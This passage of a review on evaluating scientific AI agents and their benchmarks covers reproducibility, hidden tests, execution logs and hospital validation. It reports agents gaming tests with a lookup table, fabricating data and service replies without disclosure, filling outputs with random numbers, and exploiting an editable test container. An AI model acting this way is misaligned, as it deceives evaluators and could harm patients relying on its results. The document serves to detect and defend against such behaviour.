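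Fixing a repository at one version keeps its code the same, but not the outside resources it depends on, such as model weights and live databases. A lab can change who may download its weights. A live database grows, so a benchmark that stores 599 as the number of KRAS variants in ClinVar will one day fail a wrapper that correctly returns 610. Using a frozen copy of the database avoids that false failure, but doesn't test whether the wrapper works with the live service.

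Moving a benchmark to another machine can make correct solutions lose marks, even when the benchmark is only months old. In *Veritas*, Zhang and colleagues reran the reference solutions of Terminal-Bench-Science, and 30 of 70 fell short of full marks. They attribute these failures to their own environment, not to the benchmark, so the result isn't proof that the benchmark has decayed. But an agent tested in that environment could have failed the same tasks even if its work was correct.

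Defenders of pinned benchmarks can reasonably reply that a working reference solution, such as those in ToolArena, at least shows that a task is possible. *PRBench* (Qiu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) asks agents to reproduce the results of physics papers. Experts first reproduced each paper themselves, so an agent's failure can't be explained by the task being impossible.

A reference solution shows only that the task was possible on that machine at that time, so evaluators should rerun it alongside the agent. It also doesn't show that the task is sound as described. For example, ScienceAgentBench's reference solution for the ECG task could run perfectly because its author knew which file to read. Evaluators should also submit an empty solution and confirm that it fails.

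### Passing the tests without doing the work

In one task from *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent had to write a compiler for the C programming language and could see some of the tests. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its own "compiler" only looked up answers in that table, and it passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the search procedure selected the version with the higher visible score.

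Reward hacking means that an agent pursues the score instead of the goal. Zhao and colleagues apply the term too broadly when they use it for the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores. Deliberate cheating was rare, and more often the agent wrote parts that worked separately but not together. One database program passed all of its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. ToolMaker's ESM-2 wrapper failed in a similar way, because it worked only until it was given a masked protein.

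Scientific agents also produce output that only looks right:

- In *gwBenchmarks* (Islam, Wadekar and Zhou, 2026), a set of eight tasks on gravitational waves, some agents submitted placeholder outputs or dummy models with hard-coded error values. Two of 15 agent configurations failed the integrity checks and got no score.
- On PRBench, some agents made up data to fit the required file format. The best agent scored 92% for following instructions but 21% for the accuracy of its data.
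- In *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), which deliberately withholds data or tools, six of seven models replaced a required call to an online service with a fake one. One invented a complete reply, including a message number and usage statistics, and wrote a report on it without mentioning this.
- Earth-science agents described in *From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) reacted to failed downloads by filling variables named like model output with random numbers.

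The usual protections include hidden tests, fresh inputs and execution logs, which catch different problems. Fresh inputs are data made after the agent's language model finished training. They matter because TM-Bench's tests are public, and a newer model may have been trained on them. An execution log records which programs ran and which files they read.

| What the agent delivers | Hidden tests | Fresh inputs | Execution log |
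| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A table of answers to the visible tests | Catch it | Catch it | Shows that the real work never ran |
| Random numbers in the right format | Catch it only if they check values | Help only with a check of the values | Shows that the domain model never ran |
| An invented reply from an online service | May miss a plausible one | May miss a plausible one | Shows that no request went out |
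| Real model output after wrong preprocessing | Catch it only if they check values | Help only with a check of the values | Looks normal unless it records the prepared input |

Hidden tests don't help if they check only the form of the output. For this reason, random noise would probably pass at least nine of TM-Bench's 15 tasks. Logs are also unreliable if the agent can edit them. The *Veritas* paper mentions an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified and two other benchmarks without solving any task, because the tests ran in a container that the agent could modify. The log and the grader should therefore be kept outside the agent's container. In gwBenchmarks, a separate program recalculates every score on the complete validation data, so an agent gains nothing by reporting a good score for itself.

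Developers can also block some faked results directly. The Earth-science team now has a program that scans the agent's code for random numbers presented as model output and stops the run if it finds any. A tool that can't reach its real data source has to return an explicit failure.

### What a hospital or laboratory still has to check

Wölflein and colleagues warn that passing TM-Bench's tests doesn't guarantee that a tool will work correctly in every real situation, and that using these tools in clinical research requires further validation and expert oversight. For example, a UNI wrapper that passes has matched reference vectors for three images, but it may still mishandle images from a hospital's own scanners, stains and file formats.

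The hospital should therefore run the agent on its own past cases and compare the output with the results of someone who knows the model and with the hospital's own diagnoses or measurements. No general benchmark can replace the comparison with diagnoses or measurements, because only local cases show whether the model is accurate for the hospital's patients.

A perfect score is stronger evidence when it comes from more cases. If a tool makes no mistakes in *n* independent cases, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. That is 5% after 60 cases and 1% after 300. Image patches from the same patient are not independent, so 300 patches from ten patients may provide little more evidence about new patients than ten cases would.

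Deliberate failures, such as a renamed weights file or a cut database connection, take less time to test. If an agent writes to patient records, the tester has to check the records directly. Asking the agent to check its own work is a poor substitute. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, agents checked only the format of their answers in about three quarters of runs, and stronger instructions to verify the answers made very little difference.

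A laboratory should run the same case several times, save the exact versions of the language model, wrapper and weights, and repeat the local tests when any of them changes. If a provider updates its language model without notice, running a small set of known cases every week may be the only way to detect the change.
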